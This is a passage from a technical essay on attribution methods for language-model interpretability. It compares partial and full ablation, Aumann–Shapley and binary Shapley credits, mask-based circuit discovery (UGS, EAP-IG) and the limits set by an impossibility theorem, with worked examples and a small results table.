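Zero activity is a difficult starting point because language models normalise the input to each layer, rescaling it to a fixed size. If every component that feeds a layer falls to half strength, the normalised input stays the same. The outcome therefore stays flat as the components weaken and changes suddenly only near zero.

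Credits can become extreme when a path starts near zero and the components' sum is normalised. Suppose two components contribute 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions, and the next layer takes only the first direction as input. After normalisation, that input is 3/5 at any common level above zero. On the straight path from level 0.01 to 1, the credits are 1.77 and −1.77. Starting from 0.001, they are 2.65 and −2.65, and they grow without limit as the starting level approaches zero. Completeness still holds, because the credits sum to zero and the outcome does not change. Real networks add a small constant that limits this growth, but the limit is unrelated to what the components do. A path between two activities that occur in the network avoids the problem unless it passes close to zero.

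Averages over many prompts can also hide sudden changes. If the answers to 100 prompts flip from right to wrong at different, evenly spaced levels of one component's ablation, average accuracy falls in a straight line, although no single response changes gradually. Half the effect at half ablation then means that half of the prompts have failed. Investigators should therefore plot some individual curves as well as the mean.

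### Training with partial masks

Researchers also use partial ablation to search for circuits by learning a mask that assigns each edge a number between 0 (corrupted) and 1 (clean). Training adjusts the numbers to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. The circuit consists of the edges whose final numbers exceed a cut-off.

Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), the mask method in the benchmark, estimates the probability θ that each edge belongs to the circuit. On each training step, the edge gets a random level between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ). Otherwise it is fully clean or fully corrupted. The average level is always θ. At θ = 0.5, the edge is partly lesioned on 25% of steps, fully clean on 37.5%, and fully corrupted on 37.5%. At θ = 0.9, it is partly lesioned on 9% of steps. Partial states are therefore common while an edge's place in the circuit is uncertain,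 and they disappear as training moves θ toward 0 or 1.

A mask is useful for finding a small set of components that suffices, but its final θ values are not shares of the credit, and its zeros do not show that the dropped components are idle. A backup pair, for example, performs no better than either component alone, so training that rewards small circuits will keep one and drop the other. Which one survives may depend on the starting values. The Aumann–Shapley value gives each component 1/2.

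In the benchmark, UGS came close to EAP-IG on CMD for the name task but did worse on multiple choice. It also needed too much memory to run on the larger models, even on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes. One entry in the shared task sped up mask training by using EAP-IG scores as the mask's starting values.

### Are partial states more natural than removal?

Supporters of activation patching argue that it gives a component only values that it takes on some input. A blend of two such values may be one that no input produces. For example, there is usually no word halfway between the vectors for "John" and "Sally". This counts against graded lesions, but a full patch also puts the network in a state that no sentence produces, because one component carries information from the corrupted sentence while its neighbours carry information from the clean one.

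Moving the inputs has the advantage of keeping the activities consistent with each other, even if the blended sentence is strange, because the network computes them all from that same sentence. Hanna and colleagues tested a variant from another software package that interpolates the outputs of all components at once, and it was less faithful than moving the inputs on five of the six tasks. This fits the idea that inconsistent states give misleading results, but the variant also computes its scores differently. One could check the idea directly by measuring how far the activities in each kind of state are from those on ordinary text.

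A stronger argument for the straight path is that a component's credit does not depend on how researchers linearly recombine the other components. This matters in a hidden layer because the meaningful components may be directions that combine many of the layer's activities, and researchers can choose those directions in many ways. For example, if F = h1·h2·h3, with every activity equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, the binary Shapley value gives h3 a credit of 1/3. If h1 and h2 are replaced with their sum and difference, the difference is 0 at both the baseline and the actual activity, so h3 shares the credit with the sum alone and gets 1/2. The straight path gives h3 1/3 in both cases. The same consistency made the straight path attractive for redrawn brain maps, but it matters more here because a hidden layer rarely has agreed boundaries. The argument is weaker for whole attention heads,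 which the network's design defines.

Full removal can also mislead because the remaining components may compensate. Dixit and colleagues removed the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic from their language model, over a quarter of the total, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by only 14%. Removing one high-contributing expert reduced accuracy by a similar amount. The model may have redundant experts, or the remaining experts may compensate for the missing ones.

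A partial lesion avoids compensation only if the compensation starts after the component has already lost some strength. Suppose a backup takes over once component 1 falls below half strength and holds the outcome at 1/2, so the outcome is max(t1, 1/2), where t1 is the strength of component 1. Removing component 1 lowers the outcome by 1/2. The slope at the intact state, t1 = 1, is 1, which describes what component 1 contributes before the backup responds. Both numbers are correct, and attribution patching gives the second. A backup that responds to any weakening still hides the loss at every dose.

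### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and co-authors proved a more general objection. The credits from a complete and linear attribution method can fail to predict the effect of changing an input, and for rich enough classes of models they may do no better than guessing. The binary Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley value are both complete and linear.

Even in a system with one component, the component's credit does not determine whether partial ablation raises or lowers the outcome. Completeness requires the credit to equal F(1) − F(0), which is 1 for both F = t and F = 4t − 3t². Halving the component from t = 1 lowers the outcome to 0.5 in the first case and raises it to 1.25 in the second.

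One reply is that the credit is meant only to divide the total difference between two states, and in this example it gives that difference correctly. An investigator who wants to know the effect of halving a component can halve it and measure the result. This is a good reply when credits are used to account for a total difference, but accepting it means giving up the common practice of reading a large credit as a prediction that a small change will matter.

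A second reply is that trained networks may be much better behaved than the functions in the proof. Shah and colleagues found support for this in three image classifiers, where one score per component predicted the effects of large random lesions well. Their scores, however, are fitted for prediction and need not add up to the total, so the theorem leaves open whether complete credits, which must add up to it, would predict as well.

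Sarpong and Commey take the theorem to mean that disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable. They cite a study of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Disagreement this large is a reason to report the method and the baseline with every credit. It is not a reason to prefer partial lesions to full ones, or the reverse, because the theorem applies to both.

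### Tests that would separate the scores

For predicting the loss from removing one component, exact patching is correct by definition, so a gradient score's only possible advantage is that it uses less compute. Zhang and Wang's comparison of errors at equal compute is the right test. For finding a small circuit, the benchmark is suitable, but it should also include the binary Shapley value for comparison. Sampling enough orders for 32,491 edges would be very slow, but GPT-2-small has only 144 attention heads, so comparing the methods on heads is feasible.

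To test how well credits predict the outcomes of random joint lesions, an investigator could extend Shah and colleagues' test by drawing a random level for each component instead of a random set to ablate. For t1·t2², the table shows how well each set of credits would do, measured by the correlation between the true outcome and a prediction that weights each component's level by its credit.

| Random lesions | Binary Shapley, 1/2 and 1/2 | Aumann–Shapley, 1/3 and 2/3 | Best possible weights |
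|---|---|---|---|
| Each component removed half of the time | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Each level drawn evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The binary value does clearly better on full lesions, and the Aumann–Shapley value does only slightly better on partial ones. A correlation near 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that the credits are right. If all components always have the same level, every set of positive weights gives the same correlation, so this test cannot distinguish the two values in the case the Aumann–Shapley value was designed for.

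A better test for that situation is to weaken every component to the same random level, repair one of them slightly, and record the gain. With exact measurements, the average gains per unit restored are the Aumann–Shapley credits by definition, so the test would show how much accuracy is lost by using an estimate that takes less computation, such as EAP-IG. It would also show whether the binary Shapley value, computed from full lesions alone, ranks the repairs in the same order.
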